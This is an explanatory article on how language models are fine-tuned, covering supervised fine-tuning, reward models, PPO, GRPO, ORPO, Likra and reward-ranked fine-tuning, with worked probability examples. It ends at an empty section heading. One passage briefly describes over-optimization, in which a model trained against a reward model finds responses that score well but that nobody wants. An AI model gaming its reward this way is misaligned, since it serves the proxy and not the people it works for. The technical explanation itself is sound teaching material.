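# Supervised fine-tuning on best responses, and reward-ranked and hindsight methods that learn from worse ones

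## How language models are fine-tuned from demonstrations, ratings and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text from the internet, and trains it further on examples of good responses. Developers collect prompts together with responses they would like to see, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The method is simple, and current assistants usually go through some form of it before any other fine-tuning. SFT uses only responses worth imitating, but several other methods keep most of its simplicity and also use inferior responses, meaning responses that someone rated below another response to the same prompt, or that a checker judged wrong. Some of these methods only identify the inferior responses and discard them. Others train on them with a label or a written comment attached, or directly lower their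 probability.

Pretraining alone leaves a model awkward to use. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model answers that the capital is Paris.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses an example vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each step produces 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

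The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. Here the action is the response, and "policy" simply means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

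Such products get small very quickly. If a model gave every token the same probability, a nine-token sentence would have, by Patel's arithmetic, a probability of about $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$. Training therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response given the prompt:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

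If a model gives the three tokens of a response the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole response has probability 0.36, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.02. Most of the loss comes from the middle token, which has the lowest probability. Training averages this loss over the dataset and changes the parameters step by step to reduce it.

Pretraining uses the same loss. SFT differs mainly in its data and in some settings. Developers usually leave out the prompt tokens when summing the loss, so that the model learns to produce responses and not user questions, and they use a much lower learning rate. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model whose peak learning rate fell from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT.

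A lower loss doesn't always mean better responses, because the loss measures how closely the model matches one particular wording, and people care about more than that. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, as the loss on held-out demonstrations got worse. They trained for 16 passes anyway because human ratings kept improving.

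### Three kinds of data

Plain SFT trains a model on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses for a training set of roughly 13,000 prompts. Human writing is slow and expensive, and later projects have relied on text from stronger models instead. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples for SFT, most of them synthetic. A demonstration from either source carries no information about how good any other response would have been.

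Rankings and ratings do carry that information, and picking the best of several responses takes less work than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. However, the judgments are noisy. Two labelers agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time.

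The third kind of data is a numerical score that a machine can give to any new response. One source of scores is a reward model, which developers train on human or AI preferences. It is typically a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and response. The standard training method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one response to the other:

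$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs that people have compared, where $y_w$ is the response they preferred. The formula uses only gaps, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model's zero is therefore arbitrary, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

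When Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. This is a respectable result, since labelers agreed with one another about as often, but a reward model's score is still a proxy for what people want. A language model trained hard enough to raise that score can find responses that score well but that nobody would like, a problem usually called over-optimization.

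A program can replace the reward model when a question has a definite answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training against "a *learned* judge" from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), giving a response 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This avoids the noise of human preference, but it is coarse, because a careful solution with one slip at the end gets the same 0 as gibberish.

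### How reinforcement learning uses the scores

The SFT loss has no place for a score. Reinforcement learning does. The model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a reward model or checker scores them, and the parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the gradient term is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable. The factor $A$, the advantage, measures how much better the response did than the model's average on that prompt. With $A = 1$ this is exactly an SFT step on the response. With a negative $A$ the step reverses and the response becomes less probable. That reversal is the plainest case of a negative signal, which is any part of a training update that depends on a response having been judged bad.

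Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates the average with a second network, the value model, that learns alongside the policy. It also limits how far one batch can move the model. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model generated the batch, and once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the favoured direction, the token stops contributing to the update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out, is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

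$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight responses are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one response is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Some researchers remove the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every response gets the same score. Lambert cautions that these prompts may include the hardest ones, where a rare success is worth learning from.

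Both algorithms often come with a restraint that keeps the model near its starting point. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate, though it is not symmetric: swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number. Developers subtract $\beta$ times the divergence between the current policy and a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from the expected reward. The policy that maximizes this combined objective has a known form,

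$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4. A worse response therefore becomes less likely the further its reward falls short, but its probability never reaches zero. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training on maths and code drop the KL penalty.

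These algorithms are on-policy, or close to it, because they train on responses sampled from the current version of the model. Ordinary SFT is not on-policy, since people or other models wrote its responses. In work on preference data, according to Lambert, "on-policy" can also cover responses from the checkpoint where training began.

### From InstructGPT to the search for something simpler

Researchers had trained agents from human comparisons since the 2010s, at first on video games and simulated robots. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues made the approach the standard method for language models. They used SFT on demonstrations, then trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts. Their labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. SFT models outperformed GPT-3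 given a well-chosen prompt, and PPO models outperformed SFT models. The comparison between PPO and SFT does not isolate the value of bad responses, because the PPO models also used far more prompts and many new human judgments.

PPO was hard to run and took a lot of computing power. It uses up to four large models (the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model) and has to generate new text throughout training. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT's release many companies doubted they needed any of this, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. In 2023 several groups looked for methods that would use ratings but train about as simply as SFT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) was one attempt, meant to avoid PPO's constant sampling. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) runs SFT on the model's own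 highest-scoring samples, and Chain of Hindsight puts good and bad responses into one training sequence with feedback that compares them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning has taken up a growing share of training since late 2024, largely because of automatic checkers, and Lambert concludes that simpler substitutes built on limited fine-tuning never made it unnecessary. Larger training recipes still include these simpler methods. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that helped make checker-based training popular, went through a stage of SFT on about 800,000 examples, built by filtering samples from an earlier reinforcement learning stage.

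### Four responses to one prompt

A real model assigns probability to an enormous number of possible responses, but comparing methods by hand is easier if we pretend there are only four.

| Response | Description | Reward | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| B | Acceptable | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C | Plausible but wrong | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | Nonsense | 0 | 0.05 |

The model's most likely response is wrong and receives the same reward as nonsense. The average reward of a sample is 0.20 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35.

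Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is $-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which comes to 1.16 here. Four equally likely responses would give the maximum, 1.39, and a model that always gave the same response would have an entropy of 0. The KL divergence from the model in the table to an even spread of 0.25 each is 0.22, and in the other direction it is 0.28.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Suppose a checker accepts A and B. A single sample then passes with probability 0.45, while at least one of four independent samples passes with probability $1 - 0.55^4$, about 0.91. Models with the same Pass@1 can differ widely in Pass@k. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for every $k$. A model that has a 50% chance of solving any problem with each sample also has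 a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@4 is 94%.

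## What training on the best response alone teaches about the worse ones

SFT lowers the probability of inferior responses even though none appear in its data. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the demonstrated response lowers the total probability of all the others. How much each one loses depends on how probable it was, not on its quality.

### The gradient on each response's score

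A language model first computes a score for every option, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In a real model the options are tokens. In the example with four responses, we can give each whole response a logit of its own. If the demonstration is A, the SFT loss is

$$L = -\log \pi_A = -z_A + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

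The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_i$ is just $\pi_i$, and the first term adds −1 for A only. Gradient descent moves the logits against the derivative, so a step of size $\eta$ raises A's logit by $\eta(1-\pi_A)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta\pi_i$. With $\eta = 1$:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.45 |
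| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is each old probability multiplied by $e$ to the power of its change, then rescaled so that the four add up to 1. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.57, which is a lot for one step on one demonstration. C loses the most probability, but only because it was the most probable. If B and C swapped rewards, the probabilities in the table would stay the same, and an acceptable answer would lose the most. The nonsense response's probability hardly changes. A second step raises A's probability to 0.64, and many more would bring it close to 1, leaving B, C and D close to 0. A reinforcement learning update would distinguish B from C, because B's reward is 0.25 above the model's average and C's is 0.35 below it.

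We can also write the SFT step as a reinforcement learning step with a peculiar reward:

$$\nabla \log \pi(A \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = A]}{\pi(A \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The implied reward is 1/0.20 = 5 for A and 0 for B, C and D. If A's probability had been 0.01, its implied reward would have been 100. *On the Generalization of SFT* calls this implied reward structure problematic and proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability. This one-line change beat standard SFT on several difficult tests. It makes the steps on improbable tokens smaller, but it adds no information about whether B is better than C.

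### Responses that share parameters

So far we have assumed that training can change each response's logit independently. But in a neural network the same parameters produce all the logits, so a step that raises one response's logit also tends to raise the logits of similar responses. A plausible wrong answer can have the same format and vocabulary as the right one, and most of the same steps.

Suppose that 80% of any push on A's logit carries over to C's, and the other way round, while B and D remain independent. A's logit now rises by 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40. C's logit changes by −0.50 + 0.8 × 0.80 = +0.14, so training on the correct answer raises the wrong one. Four steps in a row give these probabilities:

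| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Answer A now takes four steps to reach a probability of 0.45, instead of one. By then C is at 0.43 instead of 0.31, and the acceptable answer B has fallen to 0.09 instead of 0.20. The average reward is 0.50 instead of 0.57.

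C's small rise and later fall also show up in real models. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how one training step on an example $(x_u, y_u)$ changes the model's predictions for another input $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the derivative from the first table, $\pi$ minus 1 for the target and $\pi$ for everything else. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits for $x_u$ also moves those for $x_o$. The 80% above corresponds to an entry in $\mathcal{K}$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability and keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with handwritten digits. When a network trains on an image of a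 4, its probability of answering "4" also rises for images of a 9, because the two look alike. For a language model, the input includes the response so far, so the kernel also depends on how similar two responses are.

They then fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the preferred responses from 5,000 preference pairs. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. It rose throughout for the preferred responses. For the rejected responses, it rose slightly at first and then fell, as it did for paraphrases of the preferred responses and even for unrelated English sentences. For random strings of words, it fell from the start because they have too little in common with the training data to get any indirect lift. The initial rises reverse because $\mathcal{G}$ shrinks as the model fits its demonstrations, which weakens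 the indirect lift until the general downward push from the softmax outweighs it.

Preferred responses to *other* questions in the training set kept becoming more likely, even though they were wrong for the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some hallucinations, where a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to another. They also found that responses written by ChatGPT are all very similar, whatever they mean, when similarity is measured by how much training on one response affects another. Similarity measured this way can therefore depend more on style than on whether an answer is right. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) later extended the analysis to GRPO, where the training responses change at every iteration.

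In another experiment, Ren and Sutherland prepared a model for DPO by fine-tuning it on both the preferred and the rejected responses, without marking which were which. ChatGPT and Claude compared its output with that of a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses alone, and each chose the output of the model trained on both about 47% of the time. Training on the rejected responses as if they were good therefore did a little harm. Rejected responses in this kind of data are often reasonable, so the result may not hold where the worse responses are plainly wrong.

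### Rejected responses in ORPO's experiments

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) had already fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired assistant replies. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses rose together, and those of the rejected responses sometimes ended up higher. Developers want some of this rise, because a rejected reply in HH-RLHF is still a turn in a conversation with an assistant, and a model that has only seen web text needs to move towards that format. The problem is that the gap in log-probability between good and bad replies stays small.

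Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say has no mechanism to penalize rejected responses. That is only partly right, because the derivation shows that the loss lowers the probability of every option except the target at every position. Shared parameters explain the result better, because the decrease is spread over everything the model might write, while the increase goes mostly to text that resembles the demonstration. Ren and Sutherland saw rejected responses become less likely again later in training, but Hong and colleagues did not, possibly because their runs were shorter. The SFT baselines in *ORPO* made only one pass through the data, whereas Ren and Sutherland's graphs cover six.

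To widen the gap, Hong and colleagues added a term to the SFT loss. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) needs a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ for each prompt, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

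Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which stops long responses from having tiny odds merely because they are long. A descent step on the extra term moves the parameters by

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 + \text{OR}}\left(\frac{\nabla \log P(y_w \mid x)}{1 - P(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla \log P(y_l \mid x)}{1 - P(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where OR is the ratio of the odds. The factor in front is close to $\lambda$ when the model favours the rejected response and shrinks towards zero once the chosen response is far ahead.

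In the four-response example, suppose that A is chosen, C is rejected, and the logits are independent. The odds are 0.25 for A and 1 for C, so OR is 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value Hong and colleagues used for one of their larger models, the extra term adds 0.28 to A's logit and subtracts 0.33 from C's. After one step, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.56, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.05. Plain SFT left C at 0.31 and B at nearly the same probability as here, so the extra reduction falls almost entirely on C, the response marked as worse.

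The same thing happened in training. With the penalty, the log-probability of rejected responses fell while that of chosen responses rose about as much as under SFT. Hong and colleagues then compared the models' outputs using a reward model as judge. ORPO beat SFT in 78–84% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 69–81% on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The judge had been trained on preference pairs from these datasets, which favours methods that train on both responses over SFT, which trains only on the chosen one. Against DPO, which also trains on both, ORPO won 42–71% of comparisons, doing better with larger models. So the evidence that rejected responses help is stronger than the evidence that the odds ratio is the best way to use them. ORPO models also gave less varied answers to the same prompt than DPO models did.

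### A model trained on wrong answers

ORPO uses good and bad responses in a single update, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated them completely. They started with Mistral-7B, an open model, and trained two small sets of additional weights (LoRA adapters) on top of it. One, the positive head, learned from questions paired with correct answers by ordinary SFT. The other, the negative head, learned from questions paired with *incorrect* answers, also by ordinary SFT. To choose among the options in a multiple-choice question, the combined model scores each answer $a$ to question $q$ by

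$$\log p^+(a \mid q) - \log p^-(a \mid q)$$

and picks the highest. Hamdan and Yuret call the model Likra, for likelihood ratio. It favours an answer that is more probable as a correct answer than as a wrong one. An answer that merely sounds natural is likely under both heads, and the subtraction cancels that advantage.

We can build a small version with the four responses. Let the positive head take one SFT step on A, as in the first table, and let the negative head take one step on C from the same starting point. The negative head then gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.13, 0.16, 0.67 and 0.04. The log-ratios are 1.22 for A, 0.22 for both B and D, and −0.78 for C. The model ranks C last, though C is still the second most probable response under the positive head. B and D tie because neither head has trained on them. A negative example helps the model avoid the error it contains, and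 similar errors where parameters are shared, but it won't teach the model that nonsense is worse than an acceptable answer.

The main experiment used the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt and one of the wrong ones is salt water. There were 6,615 questions for training and 1,172 for testing. Accuracy was 60.0% for the base model, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers and 81.2% for Likra. The gains were similar in other settings:

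| Model | Benchmark | Before | SFT | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

The learning curves also differ in shape. SFT gained less than one point each time the number of correct examples doubled. Likra's accuracy jumped when the negative head had been trained on between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points. Correct examples were almost unnecessary, since the curve looked much the same when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the untouched base model.

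A few hundred wrong answers to other questions can hardly teach a model the science it needs for the test. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the pretrained model already had the knowledge, hidden by the probability it gives to plausible falsehoods. Their measurements on test questions fit this. The positive head made correct answers more likely but did not make the tempting wrong ones much less likely. The negative head made the wrong answers more likely and the correct ones less likely, although its fine-tuning data contained no correct answers.

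They also varied the kind of wrong answer. The negative head learned most from near misses, the incorrect options for the same question, and less from wrong answers taken from other ARC questions. Even irrelevant text from another benchmark, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a chemistry question, brought accuracy to 70%, compared with 66% for SFT. Such text contains no information about scientific errors, so this gain needs another explanation. A head trained on it may learn how probable each phrase is regardless of the question, and subtracting that would correct the model's bias towards common phrases. If so, roughly 4 of the 15 points that Likra gained over SFT do not come from learning from mistakes.

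A second possible confound is the way benchmarks are written. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested models on the answer options without the question. LLaMA-2 70B still picked the right option in HellaSwag 58.5% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so their styles may differ. A negative head could therefore score well by recognizing machine-written text, without learning anything about truth. The paper did not test Likra, and ARC's answers have no such split in authorship, so Likra's result on ARC is more convincing than its result on HellaSwag. Training a negative head on wrong answers without their questions would help show whether it relies on style.

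The greatest limit is that Likra only scores answers it is given, and Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that generating text with two heads is difficult. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also easier than producing a good one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested near misses in models that write out solutions to maths problems. It used reinforcement learning with the reward reversed to train a model to produce convincing solutions with wrong answers, then used these as the rejected responses in DPO. Across three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, these near misses raised average scores by less than one point in the main results, though the abstract gives a gain of 2.03%. Ordinary wrong samples lowered the average in all three, by about four points in the worst case. Near misses again worked better than ordinary wrong samples,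 but the improvement was far smaller than the one on ARC.

### What perfect imitation would achieve

SFT can still teach the model that C is wrong. Suppose a demonstrator answers the same prompt many times, giving response $i$ with probability $p_E(i)$. The average SFT loss is then the demonstrator's entropy, which training can't change, plus the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_E \,\|\, \pi)$. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's. The push on each logit becomes $p_E(i) - \pi_i$. If the demonstrator gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, the initial pushes are +0.50 for A, +0.05 for B, −0.50 for C and −0.05 for D. B now goes up and C goes down, though nobody rated either, because the demonstrations contain B and never C.

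With unlimited data and a perfect fit, then, SFT reproduces the demonstrator, including everything the demonstrator avoids. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it can get there more efficiently than researchers had thought. Behaviour cloning is the name for SFT in robotics and game playing. The traditional worry is that a small early error takes the imitator into situations that the expert never faced, where it makes further errors, so that the damage could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues prove a better bound for the logarithmic loss that language models use. If the expert is deterministic, the same parameters serve every step, and the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the gap between expert and imitator is at most on the order of

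$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the sequence does not appear. They also prove that, without further assumptions, an expert who watches the learner and corrects it cannot improve on this. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. For experts who vary their behaviour at random, the guarantees are weaker.

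The theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues think expert corrections probably do help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. The guarantee also requires a close fit. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's loss on whole responses exceeds the demonstrator's by 0.02, its chance of giving a bad response exceeds the demonstrator's by at most 0.1. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that allows an average excess loss of only 0.00002 per token.

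When models fit the demonstrator imperfectly, they can have the same SFT loss but very different average rewards. Suppose a demonstrator gives A and B half the time each. One model gives A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, and another gives A and B with probability 0.3 each and the wrong answer C with 0.4. Both have an SFT loss of 1.20, but the first has an average reward of 0.96 and the second 0.48. The loss heavily penalizes giving too little probability to one of the demonstrator's responses, but it penalizes probability on a bad response the demonstrator never gives no more than probability on a harmless one.

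Some errors also persist through training. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) tests a base model on the multiple-choice questions in an SFT dataset and flags those where the model puts more than a set probability on a wrong answer. These confident errors tended to remain after SFT, and they made training slow or unstable. The formula for one training step wouldn't predict this, since it pushes confident errors down the most. They presumably persist because the network's parameters are shared, so many related facts may support the same mistake. Consistent with this, the remedy was to continue pretraining on text about the disputed knowledge before running SFT again.

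Real datasets often contain only one response per prompt, so the target for that prompt is 100% A, and training lowers the probability of B simply because B is absent. Demonstrators also make mistakes. If a demonstrator gives C in a tenth of cases, a model that imitates them perfectly will too. A method that could use ratings of those demonstrations might do better than the demonstrator.

### Mistakes that a fixed dataset leaves out

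During SFT a model predicts each token after text that the demonstrator wrote. In use it continues its own text, which may already contain an error, and good demonstrations seldom show how to continue after one. The natural remedy is to add errors and their corrections to the training data. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) describe a similar remedy for a self-driving car in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. The car had learned only from correct driving and gradually drifted onto the lane boundary. Its developers randomly shifted the camera's position in training and taught the system to steer back, which reduced the drift.

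Wu and colleagues tried this with language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They left 80% of the worked solutions intact and put one to four errors into each of the rest, following each wrong step with a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step. The loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models learned to notice and correct errors without learning to make them.

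The benefits were small. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, and on Sudoku two of the three models improved by about 10% while the third did not improve. Wu and colleagues then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. The models usually recognized artificial errors. They did much worse with natural errors, which came from a sister model fine-tuned only on clean solutions and stand in for the errors a model would make by itself. The Qwen model recognized 94% of artificial errors on Sudoku but only 8% of natural ones, and the Gemma model's rates on multiplication were 83% and 20%. The Qwen model still recognized 78% of natural errors on multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of artificial ones, and it often repeated an error after recognizing it.

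Wu and colleagues tested whether missing data could explain the failure on the multiplication task. They took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each solution. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared verbatim among the artificial ones, yet the models still failed to carry the skill over. Wu and colleagues argue that natural errors depend on context, because a model makes a particular slip where it seems plausible, whereas the artificial errors fell at random places. The data-coverage argument is therefore stricter than it first seems, since the training data have to contain the model's mistakes in the circumstances that lead to them.

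*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It measures a "blind spot", the extent to which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct in someone else's text. Fine-tuning on solutions that contain errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those solutions had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the improvement carried over to mathematical problems. SFT can evidently teach models a general habit of rechecking their work. The two findings are compatible, since Wu and colleagues' models also did well on errors of the type they had trained on, and such results depend heavily on where the errors in a test come from.

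The reliable way to collect examples of a model's own mistakes is to let the model attempt the task. In DAgger, an older algorithm from robotics, the learner acts and an expert records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reached. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for operating apps on real devices that collects part of its data in a similar way. A student model attempts the task while a teacher model scores every action and takes over when the student goes wrong. The records contain the error, the teacher's explanation of it and the recovery. The developers repeat the process as the student improves, so later rounds concentrate on the errors it still makes.

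## How reward-ranked fine-tuning filters a model's own samples

DAgger and the Xiaomi system let a model make its own mistakes but need an expert or a stronger model to correct them. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), which trains a model on its own highest-scoring samples, needs only a score for each sample. Lower-scoring responses affect which sample is kept but don't appear in the loss.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed reward-ranked fine-tuning in *RAFT* as a more efficient and more stable alternative to PPO. They sampled from the model instead of collecting a better fixed dataset because, in theory, a fixed dataset can teach the best behaviour only if it covers everything the best policy might do, and there are far too many possible responses for that.

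### The algorithm

Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of $b$ prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from the current model.
2. Score every response with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the $b$ kept responses, then begin again with the improved model.

The rounds continue until the average reward levels off. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round and made two passes over the kept responses. With $K = 32$, a round generates 65,536 responses and trains on one in 32 of them.

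A larger $K$ makes the selection stricter but requires generating more samples. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how varied the samples are. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\lambda$ and rescales, so temperatures below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Some variety is essential, because the best of $K$ identical samples is no better than the rest, but a very high temperature produces strings of odd symbols.

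There is also an optional penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$. It replaces the reward in step 2 with

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

A response loses points if the current model gives it a higher probability than the initial model does. In the first round the two models are the same, so the penalty is zero.

Without the KL penalty, RAFT ignores the scale of the reward. Doubling every score, or adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, leaves the same response ranked highest. This suits reward models, whose zero is arbitrary and whose scores are most meaningful within a single prompt. In PPO, the size of the reward affects the size of the update. Dong and colleagues tested this difference by adding random noise and prompt-specific offsets to the scores. PPO converged more slowly and reached a lower true reward,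 while RAFT did about as well as before. With the KL penalty, the scale matters again, because doubling $r$ has the same effect on the ranking as halving $\beta$.

RAFT also needs less memory than PPO. Generation, scoring and fine-tuning are separate steps that pass text to one another, so a computer can load one model at a time, while PPO usually keeps four in memory. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on eight 48-gigabyte GPUs.

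### Two rounds on the four responses

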